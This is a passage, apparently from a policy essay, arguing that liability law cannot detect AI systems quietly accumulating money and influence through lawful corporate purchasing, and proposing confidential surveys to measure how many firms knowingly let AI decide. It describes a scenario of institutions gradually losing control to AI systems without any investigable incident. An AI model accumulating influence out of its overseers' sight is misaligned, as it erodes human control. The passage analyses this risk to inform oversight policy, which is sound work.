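Liability also fails to detect conduct that nobody sues over. An AI system could direct a company's lawful, profitable purchases for years, and thousands of other companies could follow the same supplier's system without any single decision harming an identifiable person. Bollinger and colleagues warn that when an institution gradually loses control to a system it has authorised, there may never be a distinct incident to investigate. An absence of lawsuits therefore wouldn't show whether AI systems were quietly accumulating money and influence.

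A government that only wanted to know how common such companies were could use a confidential survey. If the answers had no consequences for the firm, *B* would be close to zero and even R would have little reason to lie. The survey could estimate how many firms knowingly let AI decide, which neither today's filings nor liability law can do. It couldn't identify R to a supplier or a court, and it would miss executives who wrongly believed they supervised the decisions.
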